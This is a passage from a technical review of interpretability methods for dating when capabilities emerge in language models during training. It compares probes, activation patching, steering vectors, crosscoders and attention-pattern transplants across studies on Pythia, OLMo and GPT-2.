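A researcher can find a direction once, usually in the finished network, or refit it at every checkpoint. If the direction the network uses changes during training, an edit along the final direction will be too weak at early checkpoints. If the cosine similarity between the final direction and the one used at a checkpoint is 0.2, only a fifth of the edit's magnitude lies along the direction in use. A fixed direction therefore tends to give a later emergence date than refitting does. The difference is also partly due to chance, because a flexible search can find a direction that happens to work.

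*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) suggests re-estimating directions that serve as a training signal, but its evidence is about how representations rotate, and it includes no edits. Using a fixed direction shows when the final direction began to work, while refitting shows when any direction did. Xun calls the direction frozen but also describes training a separate probe for each combination of model, checkpoint and task, which would make it refitted. A report on onset should state whether it used a fixed or refitted direction.

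The size of the edit matters for the same reason as in the two-weight network. In Xun's 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. An edit of size 1 was therefore about 26 times the typical size at step 1,000 but less than half of it at the end. Xun also tried other strengths and found flat curves wherever the standard edit had no significant effect, so the choice of size probably doesn't explain those null results. Where the curves aren't flat, a study should report the onset measured with a fixed edit and with one scaled to the normal variation at each checkpoint.

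Larger disturbances can change a test's result even on a trained network. Asiaee compared a digit classifier with a reduced version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one hidden layer. The two networks agreed in 99% of tests when each remaining unit's activation was swapped with that from another image 10% of the time, and in 69% when half of the activations were swapped.

The network may process a variable in one layer early in training and in another later, so the effect at a single site can vanish while the network still uses the variable. Dahiya and Blondin patched the same band of three layers at every checkpoint of the smallest model. Searching all the sites at each checkpoint avoids missing a move between layers, but it makes a false onset more likely. If each of 20 independent sites has a 5% false-positive rate, at least one will pass by chance 64% of the time. To account for this,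 the null distribution should use the largest effect among the same 20 sites for each set of random edits.

Pass-or-fail readouts measure how often an edit changes the answer. They can make the effect seem to start too late, because an edit that removes half of a 4-logit margin changes no answers. They can also make it seem to start too early. In the two-weight network, if the answer is the sign of the output, patching the hidden value changes every answer from the first checkpoint, when the output has barely moved. Measuring logits avoids both problems, but a claim about what users would see still requires measuring the answers.

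### Edits that create a new pathway

An edit can put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces, and the output then shows what the network can do in that state instead of what it normally does. One warning sign is that the edit also spoils answers to unrelated questions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) made edits meant to turn one concept into another, then applied them to questions about a third concept that the model had been answering correctly. On Llama 3.1 8B, the most effective method scored 0.56 for producing the intended change but spoiled 21% of the unrelated answers. The most selective method spoiled only 6% but scored 0.16.

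Taking the new activation from a real prompt doesn't guarantee a normal state if the patch copies only one direction, since the result mixes two prompts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong with a network that copies its input x to its output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

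Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant.

Suppose we now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A successful patch of the third unit would give the same output, but here the third unit is still 1. The output changes because the first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers some of that difference to the dormant second unit.

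Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on indirect object identification. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it has the desired effect. They searched two sites, the MLP of layer 8 and the residual stream after that layer, for a direction encoding the order of the two names. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

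They checked each direction by removing the part that later weights cannot read and patching along the rest. Each effect is the percentage reduction in the model's preference for the right name, so an effect above 100% means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name.

| Patch | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Along the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
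| Without the unreadable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Answers changed by the trained direction | 4.2% | 74.8% |

The residual-stream direction passes the check. The MLP direction loses most of its effect, and replacing the entire MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. If patching one direction works much better than patching the whole component, there is good reason to suspect a dormant pathway.

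Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the same check rejects a direction everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, they removed the unreadable part from the direction of the third unit, and the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8. The drop occurred because they did not rescale the remaining part to length 1, as the patching formula requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both this direction and the misleading one, because a single output leaves only one readable direction. The three-unit network is therefore too small to test the check. In GPT-2, the MLP has 3,072 hidden units and writes to 768 dimensions, so the readable part can vary and the comparison is more informative.

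Wu and colleagues also consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, since the model normally gets 91.6% of answers right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, and that three components with effects this large would together reliably change it. More generally, Wu and colleagues regard dormant pathways as real features of the network and reject the word "illusion".

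For dating a capability, the name matters less than whether the pathway operates without the edit. Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect. Such an effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned, so it can't show when the MLP learned something.

### Backup components

An edit can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a real contribution. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which removing one component of a language model caused later, normally inactive components to take over. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" calls this the hydra effect. The consequences depend on the kind of edit. For example, suppose there are two heads, and the readout is 4 when they do their job and −2 when they don't.

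| Edit | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restore one head in the corrupted run | 4, full recovery | −2, no recovery |
| Ablate one head in the clean run | 4, no effect | −2, full effect |

A network might learn the task with one head and later develop a backup head. Ablating only the original head would affect the output at first but not once the backup had developed. If we required a lasting effect, we might fail to date the capability, even though the network kept both the original head and the ability. Ablating the heads together, as well as separately, reveals the backup.

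### What patching one site at a time can miss

In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) study this problem more generally. They ask which explanations an experiment could tell apart, given the internal states it reaches, before anyone looks at the readouts.

Suppose head A has output a and feeds head B, whose output b normally equals a. Both outputs are 0 on the clean prompt. The readout could be a + b, or it could be a + b + a(b − a). Changing A's output to 2 makes B recompute to 2, and the readout is 4 under both explanations. Changing B's output to 3 leaves A's at 0, and the readout is 3 under both. Patching one head at a time can't distinguish the explanations, because the extra term is zero when b = a or a = 0. Setting A's output to 2 and B's to 3 together does distinguish them, since the first explanation predicts 5 and the second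 predicts 7.

As the number of heads grows, patching one head at a time leaves a larger share of the possible terms undetermined. Kadu and colleagues considered all formulas up to the third degree, with each head's output a linear function of the earlier ones. With two heads, patching one at a time leaves 3 of the 10 independent terms undetermined, and with five heads it leaves 40 of 56. Other kinds of connection between heads leave fewer undetermined, and their idealised softmax connections leave none.

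They then examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Patching one site at a time never missed an interaction completely, because real states scatter around the idealised lines. But in 171 runs, the interaction they predicted was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both sites together. They also warn against comparing designs that use edits of different ranges. Joint patching at first seemed worse at detecting some interaction in 105 runs, but this number fell to 9 when they matched the ranges.

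To test for an interaction directly, they use four readouts. Y(u, v) is the readout with A set to u and B set to v, and 0 means that a head keeps its clean output:

contrast = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

If the heads contribute separately, the contrast is zero. In the example, the first explanation gives 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0 and the second gives 7 + 2 − 3 + 0 = 6. The test needs a run in which A changes while B stays fixed, which ordinary patching doesn't include.

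Kadu and colleagues applied the test to pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small's known circuit for indirect object identification. In each pair, the earlier head makes the later one attend less to the repeated name, and the later head copies the right name to the output. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by 2.62% of that effect's typical size, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts met both size limits they had registered in advance. They could not tell whether the interaction was larger than that between unrelated heads, because most unrelated pairs gave contrasts too close to numerical noise.

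This is good evidence that the two effects are nearly additive in that network. The test doesn't measure how the first head changes the second head's output, because it holds that output fixed. All the networks were fully trained, so someone tracing a circuit through training would need to repeat the test at several checkpoints. Heads whose effects are additive at the end of training may have interacted earlier.

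### Maps that fit any network

Interchange interventions need a map from the network's activations to the variables of the proposed algorithm. The simplest map assigns each variable to some neurons, a linear map assigns it to directions in activation space, and a non-linear map can be another neural network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. Two of these assumptions are that each layer's activations still identify the input and that, for any required output, each layer has activations that can produce it.

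These assumptions help explain the result. If the hidden state identifies the input, a powerful enough map can compute the right answer itself and then output a hidden state that makes the later layers produce that answer. The researcher may then attribute to the network a computation that the map performed.

The proof assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments included networks that had not learned it. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for indirect object identification whose only internal variable is the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights. In Pythia-410M, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every checkpoint they tested, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit later in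 training. The fit of a linear map roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

The same checkpoints can therefore give an onset at step 0 or thousands of steps later, depending on the map. The linear map's date is more believable here, but Sutter and colleagues can't justify allowing only linear maps in general, since networks seem to store some information non-linearly. A linear map would date a variable stored that way too late or miss it.

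Testing on new cases helps, because the learned map failed when the training and test prompts used different names. A researcher who uses a non-linear map should fix its size in advance, test it on unseen names and also fit it to the step 0 checkpoint. If the map succeeds there, it can't be used to date anything the network learned.

### Error guarantees

Even a well-designed intervention gives only an average effect over a limited number of prompts. Researchers often check this average as results come in and stop when it looks convincing, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. Asiaee adapts methods from sequential statistics to this problem.

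If the researcher fixes the number of prompt pairs n in advance and every score lies between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ the true average is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one. For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this requires 738 pairs. To allow for repeated checking, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²) at the nth pair. These smaller error probabilities add up to δ, so the guarantee covers every moment at which the researcher might stop. The price is a wider margin. At 2,000 pairs it is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a single check at the end.

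A second method narrows the margin when the scores vary little. It calculates how much a gambler would have won by betting against each possible value of the average, and discards the values for which the winnings are too large. Asiaee used both methods to measure how well 13 heads of GPT-2 small recovered performance on indirect object identification, and estimated the recovery at 0.972. The simpler method needed 1,875 pairs to establish that the recovery was at least 0.90, while the betting method needed 102.

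Scanning many sites or checkpoints requires a further correction, most simply dividing δ by the number of comparisons. Testing 144 heads at each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints involves 22,176 comparisons, which raises the number of pairs needed for a margin of 0.05 from 738 for one planned check to about 2,740 for each comparison. The number of pairs per comparison grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but every comparison needs that many runs. Asiaee also recommends comparing two explanations on the same inputs and edits, which usually reduces the noise. A real edit and its matched random edit can likewise be compared on the same inputs.

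The guarantees apply only to the chosen score, prompts and edits. They would also hold for a patch that works through a dormant pathway, and Asiaee says they don't establish whether an explanation captures the network's causal structure. They also don't cover variation between training runs, so an onset measured precisely in one run can differ from the onset under another seed.

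## What can be read from a network and what it uses

A probe and an intervention can give different dates for the same variable. In the two-weight network with its first weight frozen, a probe could read the input from the start of training, but editing the hidden value had little effect until later. Several studies have looked for this gap in language models by tracking both measures across checkpoints. They report gaps of different lengths, partly because they edited the models in different ways.

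### Probes, answers and edits in Pythia

Xun tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between step 1,000 and step 143,000. The prompts came from four families of task. The first was a plain contrast between answer formats, the second added distracting cues, the third set the right answer against one the model already favoured, and the fourth measured interference from related but wrong patterns. Each combination of model, checkpoint and family was one unit, 192 in all, and each unit got three measurements:

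- how well a probe read the target variable from the residual stream at one site
- how well the model's own answer score (the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong one) separated the two classes of prompt
- how far that score moved after adding a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction, compared with random edits

The first two measurements are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a random example from one class scores higher than a random example from the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

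The probes scored at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 onward. The models' answers improved much later:

| Model | Step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 16,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.583 | 0.607 | 0.711 |
| 2.8B | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.687 | 0.791 | 0.968 |
| 6.9B | 0.569 | 0.570 | 0.775 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| 12B | 0.524 | 0.561 | 0.662 | 0.752 | 0.909 |

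Xun concludes that the answers improve later in larger models, but the order in which the models pass depends on the pass mark. At 0.75, the 6.9B model passes before the 2.8B model, and the 1B model never passes. At 0.9, the 2.8B and 12B models pass at the last checkpoint, and the 6.9B model falls just short.

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect of the edits was within two standard deviations of that of the random edits. Four of the other five effects were negative, meaning that pushing the activations towards the right answer lowered its score, and all four came in the first 2,000 steps. If the 48 results were independent, chance would produce four or more negative effects this large about 2.5% of the time, so there is some evidence that early edits lower the right answer's score. The fifth effect was the isolated positive one in the 12B model at step 8,000.

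Xun also registered two questions in advance. The first was whether the onset moves with model size. The fitted slope was +0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to +0.87. The second was whether an index of developmental milestones moved consistently in one direction during training. Three models had negative slopes and three had slopes indistinguishable from zero, so there was no majority. One of the negative slopes, for the 2.8B model, cleared zero by less than a hundred-billionth. About a third of the units (66 of 191) developed backwards. Both verdicts were "indeterminate" under the registered rules, so Xun claims no scaling law.

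The paper's main claim is that variables become readable before they become causal. Xun's evidence is that reading came first in all 11 units of one type. But units of that type are defined as reaching the milestones in a set order, so the perfect agreement may partly result from how the units were selected. In most models the edit never had a significant positive effect, so there is no second date to compare with the first. A repeat on two sizes of OLMo-2 found the same pattern with smaller effects. Its verdict was "weak", the limit set in the plan for any replication with fewer than three sizes.

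### Whether the edit was large enough

The curves for other edit strengths were flat, but Xun does not list the strengths, so the range this rules out is unknown. No effect exceeded 0.016 logits, while random edits of the same length typically moved the score by 0.029 logits in the 6.9B model and 0.033 in the 12B model. Xun treats effects below this noise floor as unresolved. By that rule, none of the 16 results from the two largest models is resolved, including the positive one at step 8,000, so we can't tell from them whether the edit does nothing or very little.

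A somewhat larger edit would probably not have helped at the end of training. In the final 12B model, the edit changed the score by about 0.002 logits, and the typical activation along the probe's direction was 2.16. If the response is linear, an edit as large as that activation would change the score by about 0.005 logits. Even if the original edit's true effect were as large as the noise floor, the larger edit would add only about 0.07 logits.

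By then, though, the model's answers separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.909, so information about the variable must have been reaching the output. The failed edit shows at most that little of this information passes through the edited direction at that site.

Xun makes a stronger claim, that later layers use the variable less and less as training proceeds. The evidence is the ratio of the edit's effect to the typical activation along the probe's direction. That activation grew up to 57-fold during training, and at the end the ratio was no more than 0.11% in the three largest models. But a falling ratio isn't evidence for this claim, as the two-weight network shows. In that network, an edit of size 1 changes the output by b and the typical hidden value is a, so the ratio is b/a. The hidden value contributes ab to the output. If a grew 57-fold and b stayed the same, the ratio would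 fall to 1/57 of its earlier value, but the contribution would grow 57-fold.

### Why a good probe can give a bad edit

A probe's direction can be a poor choice for an edit even when the network uses the variable. Suppose the variable x is +1 or −1, n is unrelated noise, and a network has two hidden units:

first unit = x + n

second unit = n

output = first unit + second unit = x + 2n

The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, which cancels the noise and gives exactly x. An edit along the probe's direction therefore raises the first unit and lowers the second by the same amount, which leaves the output unchanged even though it depends on x. The average activations for x = +1 and x = −1 differ only in the first unit, and an edit along that difference changes the output by the full size of the edit.

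*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split in a language model judging whether statements are true. It breaks activations into features and makes two rankings of them, one by how much a probe relies on each feature and one by how much the model's answer responds to it. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped many more answers than removing the same number of random features or of features that only the probe relied on. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output but not the model's.

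### Whether the variable was too easy

A probe that scores 0.99 at the first checkpoint may be detecting something already evident from the prompt. Xun's tasks contrast answer formats, and the study reports no baseline from an untrained network. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence from the same model family, reporting that most of the interpretable features in Pythia begin to form only at around step 1,000. If a probe could read Xun's variable almost perfectly by then, it probably didn't need those features.

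Harder variables take longer to become readable. According to *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the error of a probe for truth in OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and to 0.111 in the released base model. Each probe had a million labelled examples, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to explain the higher error early in training.

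*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) compares the probe with a baseline that uses only the individual words, and also tests the probe on sentence constructions absent from the probe's training examples. A probe that passes both checks is more likely to be detecting something the network computed.

### Steering emotions and personas

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, got a different result with CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model. They saved a checkpoint every 15,000 steps and briefly trained each one on dialogues so that it could hold a conversation. To find a direction for an emotion such as anger, they compared activations on pairs of short scenarios, one with the emotion and one without, and took the main direction in which the activations differed within pairs. They added 40 times this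 direction to each of the top ten layers and had ChatGPT rate how angry the replies were.

Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when it abruptly began to work. Fear also became steerable fairly early, whereas sadness, surprise and disgust came later and remained hard to steer at the end. The model could express anger when prompted before steering could produce it. On multiple-choice questions, steering towards correct answers lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones. This resembles the early backfiring in Pythia, but She and colleagues did not compare their edits with random ones, and a large edit in any direction might harm an early checkpoint.

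The third study found that steering works almost from the start of pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. At each checkpoint, they prompted the model to write as a character with the trait and as one without it. They kept only coherent texts that fitted the prompt, and took the difference between the average activations for the two characters. Adding the evil vector to one layer, for example, made new texts more evil from 0.22% of the way through pretraining.

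Steering also began to work at different times for different personas. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked by the end of pretraining. Vectors from very early checkpoints worked on the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining. An edit can therefore work even if its direction is far from the final one.

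Moskvoretskii and colleagues regard their dates as conservative, because they can't build a vector until the model writes fluently enough to express the persona. For the same reason, they could never find with this method that steering works before prompting does.

### Why the three studies disagree

| | Pythia | CrystalCoder | OLMo-3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | Contrast between answers | Emotion | Persona |
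| Source of the direction | Weights of a probe | Main difference between paired prompts | Difference between average activations |
| Size of the edit | 1 | 40 | Fixed share of the typical activation |
| Place of the edit | One site | Top ten layers | One layer |
| Training before the edit | None | Brief dialogue training | None |
| Readout | Logit of the right answer minus its best rival | ChatGPT's rating of the text | GPT-4.1-mini's rating of the text |
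| Random edits for comparison | Yes | No | Yes |
| When the edit starts to work | No lasting effect | About 68% of training for anger | Within 0.22% of training |

The number of edited layers can by itself determine whether steering appears to work. She and colleagues tried several settings on the finished chat model, using an insult as the prompt. Adding 40 times the happiness direction to the last five or seven layers produced a puzzled but ordinary reply. Adding it at the same strength to the last eleven layers produced a delighted one. A study that edited only five layers could therefore have wrongly reported that happiness was not steerable in this model. For the personas, though, editing a single layer was enough.

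The size of the edit relative to the activations also matters. The persona study scaled every edit to the typical activation at that checkpoint, because activations in OLMo-3 change size substantially during pretraining. She and colleagues used a strength of 40 throughout. They note that the best strength was about three times larger for the Crystal models than for Amber, another model, but they did not investigate why. If the best strength also changes during training, some of the delay before 68% could come from using the wrong strength at early checkpoints.

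The dialogue training is another possible cause of delay. Every checkpoint received the same training, but later checkpoints may have learned more from it. The 68% date therefore applies to the checkpoints after this extra training, which may have shifted the date, just as finetuning shifted the apparent onset of exam skills.

The choice of direction could explain why the Pythia edits failed while the persona edits worked. A difference between class averages reflects how the two classes differ, while a probe's weights may mostly cancel noise, as in the example with two hidden units. The readouts also differ, since a rating of a whole passage accumulates small changes over many generated words, but a logit margin measures one position.

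None of the three studies varied these choices one at a time across checkpoints, so it is unknown how much each contributes. Comparisons within a study are safer because the method stays fixed. There is better evidence that anger became steerable before sadness, or evil before humour, than there is for any of the dates, although some concepts may just need a stronger edit.

### Locating a disturbance

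In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can read and what the model answers, using a variable they controlled. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added the same vector to its activations at every word of one sentence. Then they asked the model which sentence had been altered. The text held no clue, so the answer had to come from the change in activations. A probe tried to identify the sentence from the activations at the last token, where the model gives its answer.

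In the main comparison, the vector was four times as long as a typical activation. It was added at the first layer, and the probe was applied at layer 24.

| Checkpoint | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

After 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was nearly perfect, but the model's answers were no better than guessing, which gives 11.1%. By the release of the base model, the answers had become almost as accurate as the probe without any chat training.

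The right baseline for the probe is the 37.2% it scored before training, not 11.1%. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored only 11.3%, so the untrained network did carry the information. Rubin and colleagues also tested networks with random weights, with the instructions and the question removed. With a disturbance eight times the typical activation, a probe immediately after the list identified the sentence 31.5% of the time. After another 256 tokens of unrelated text, accuracy was 21.5%, compared with 10.9% when there was no disturbance. Blocking attention from the disturbed words completely removed the effect at later tokens. Attention passes a trace of the disturbance forward even in an untrained network, so finding the trace is not evidence of learning. Training did raise the probe's accuracy from 37.2% to 98.3%, but this could mean only that the trace became clearer.

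The comparison is also uneven because each probe learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model got none and had to understand the question. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the model may have failed because it couldn't follow the instructions. A few worked examples in the prompt might have shown whether that was the reason.

The results also depend on the settings. When Rubin and colleagues added the disturbance at layer 6 of the released model, the model answered correctly only 37.7% of the time, while the probe scored 83.1%. They chose the main setting after seeing the results, and the released model answered best with it. Earlier checkpoints might have done better with another setting, so the answers may have started improving sooner than the main comparison suggests.

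In one respect, this experiment is closer to the interventional criterion than an ordinary probing study, because the disturbance is an edit. By the end of training, moving the disturbance to another sentence usually changes the answer to match, so the released model uses the disturbance's location. It may not use the particular signal that the probe reads, and Rubin and colleagues did not test whether it does.

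### Dating when features become important

A crosscoder finds candidate variables automatically, whereas the edits so far required researchers to choose one first. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations of several checkpoints from one shared list of features, with only a few features active at a time. Each feature has a separate direction at every checkpoint, so researchers can follow it through training even if its direction rotates.

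Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to find out when features begin to matter for a task. They tested whether a model chooses the verb form that agrees with the subject. A feature's indirect effect (IE) is the change in

log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb)

after setting that feature to zero. A positive effect means that the feature was helping. To compare checkpoints, they convert the effects to shares:

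relative indirect effect at checkpoint c = |IE at c| / sum of |IE| over all the checkpoints

They applied this to Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Its accuracy rose from near 50% at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then stayed about the same.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
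| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied more on features for particular words and word endings, and later more on features for grammatical categories. Much of this change came after accuracy had levelled off, so a behavioural test would have missed it. Someone who studied only the final model might wrongly conclude that the preposition feature caused the original rise in accuracy.

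Comparing three checkpoints dates the preposition feature's rise in importance only to somewhere between 4 and 286 billion tokens, which is nearly all of training. The shares also omit the size and sign of the effects. Effects of −0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 give the same shares (0.25, 0.25 and 0.5) as effects of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, although the feature was initially harmful in the first case. The original effects should therefore appear beside the shares. Bayazit and colleagues also estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing each feature in turn, and they caution that such estimates don't guarantee a causal relationship.

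Ge and colleagues tracked features more closely, using 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They measured a feature's strength by the length of its direction vector at each checkpoint, which shows when the feature is present but not whether the model uses it. Around step 1,000, most features' directions turned by nearly 90 degrees, so a fixed direction from the final model would miss them at earlier steps.

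They then used gradients to find the features that mattered for three tasks, and checked the result by removing features. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features marking the end of the phrase between subject and verb. Each of three features was the largest contributor at some point in training, so the effect of any one of them could fall even though the model still did the task. Removing a few tens of top-ranked features was enough to disrupt performance across checkpoints, and keeping only a few tens was enough to recover it.

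### How post-training changes the answers

The relation between what probes can read from a model and what the model answers can change again after pretraining. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. One task was to judge whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers.

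The other main task, judging whether German texts came from a person or an AI, gave the opposite result. Laubrock measured performance by d′, which is 0 at chance, about 1 for an AUROC of 0.76, and negative when a model ranks the texts the wrong way round. The median d′ of the probes ranged from 1.35 on short chat messages to 3.70 on textbook summaries, while many of the models' answers were near or below chance. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by another 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). Here too, the readable information was mostly in the input, since simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well as the probes or better.

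Three of the six base models had public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. In two of them, OLMo 2 and Apertus, the drop on the textbook summaries came in the first stage, when the models learned to imitate example dialogues. In Apertus, d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and then stayed near zero.

To find out what had changed, Laubrock copied activations between the base and post-trained versions. From the middle layers onward, copying the activations at the words after the text transferred the change, but copying those at the text itself did not. This suggests that post-training mostly changed how the models turned the information into an answer. In earlier layers, the text's own activations sometimes contributed to the change, and they contributed strongly for the negated statements in one of four models. This means the representation did not always stay the same.

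A small amount of training data can determine whether a model's answers get better or worse. Laubrock trained the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of who had written a news article. The added judgments improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, where the clues to AI authorship are different. A developer therefore can't predict how the finished assistant will answer from a probe's success on the base model.

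### The order of events

In Pythia and OLMo 3, a probe could read the variable well before the model's answers reflected it. This order is fairly well supported for these tasks, but the length of the gap is weak evidence of when the networks learned the variable, because the probes had already succeeded by the first checkpoint in Pythia and partly succeeded before training began in OLMo 3.

The order in which a variable becomes readable and edits to it start to work is less informative, because the methods nearly fix it in advance. The steering studies all took their directions from differences in the activations. If the activations don't yet differ consistently, the direction is close to random and an edit along it will probably fail. We would therefore expect edits to work only after the variable becomes readable, even if the network was already using it in a form the method could not find.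 A fairer test would also search for directions by their effect on the output, then check whether probes can read the variable along them.

Answers can also improve before an edit works. CrystalCoder could express anger on request before researchers could steer it to do so, and Pythia's answers improved even though the edits never had a lasting effect. The first successful edit shows that the edited direction affects the output by that point in training, but the effect may have begun earlier. The network may also have been using the same information earlier through other directions or layers.

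## Testing what causes the jump

Editing a checkpoint shows what the network uses at that point in training, but not what made its score jump. To find the cause, researchers move parts between checkpoints or change the training itself.

### Necessary, sufficient or a bottleneck

A structure is necessary if the capability doesn't emerge when training is set up to prevent the structure from forming. It is sufficient if adding it to a checkpoint that fails the test makes the checkpoint pass without further training. It is a bottleneck if training is slow because the structure is slow to form. In that case, supplying the structure from the start removes most of the delay, even if the network still has other things to learn.

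The two-weight network can be solved for each of these tests. Its output is ab times the input, where the weights a and b both start at 0.01, and it passes when ab reaches 0.5.

| Change | When ab passes 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | t = 4.61 |
| Hold a at its final value, 1, and train b | t = 0.68 |
| Hold a at its starting value, 0.01, and train b | t ≈ 6,930 |
| Put the final a into checkpoints from the ordinary run | Checkpoints from t = 4.06 onward |

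Supplying *a* removes most of the delay, but that alone doesn't show that *a* is the bottleneck, because the network is symmetrical and supplying *b* has exactly the same effect. To call one part the bottleneck, a researcher also has to show that supplying the other parts helps much less.

Holding a at 0.01 makes training about 1,500 times slower, but b eventually reaches 50 and the network still passes. Someone who stopped at t = 1,000 would have wrongly concluded that a had to grow. The final value of a is enough to pass only once b has reached 0.5.

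### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tested sufficiency in language models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used ten seeds each of Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. A model counted as having a capability if, at the end of training, its top prediction after one prompt was the right token. For copying, the prompt was a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number.

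They dated each capability by binary search, which tests a checkpoint in the middle of the run, then one in the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. It works only if a model never loses the capability after gaining it, and they report that this never happened. The date they used was the midpoint between the last failure and the first pass, so for most of training the margin of error is 500 steps.

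All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to copy, but some of the smaller ones never did. According to Baherwani's blog post, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), the probability of the right number in one 410-million-parameter run stayed near zero for most of training, then rose quickly to about 0.6.

To explain such jumps, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that passed with the one just before it:

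1. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded each head's attention pattern, meaning how much each token attended to each of the others.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but replaced one head's pattern with the later one. The head still used its old weights to decide what information to copy from the tokens it attended to.
3. They measured how much this raised the probability of the right token, and repeated the test for every head.
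4. They discarded heads whose attention to the first token had increased from every position. Many heads develop this habit, known as an attention sink, and it is hard to interpret.
5. They replaced the patterns of the 16 remaining heads with the largest effects, all at once.

On copying, the later patterns of just two heads recovered most of the increase in probability. One head attended to the previous token and the other to the number to be copied. The later patterns also recovered most of the gap on the other tasks, which were completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and indirect object identification. Replacing the patterns of more heads recovered more of the gap. Baherwani and colleagues graph the recovery on each task but don't give percentages. In indirect object identification, one head's attention at the last token moved from "John", the wrong answer,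 to "Mary", the right one.

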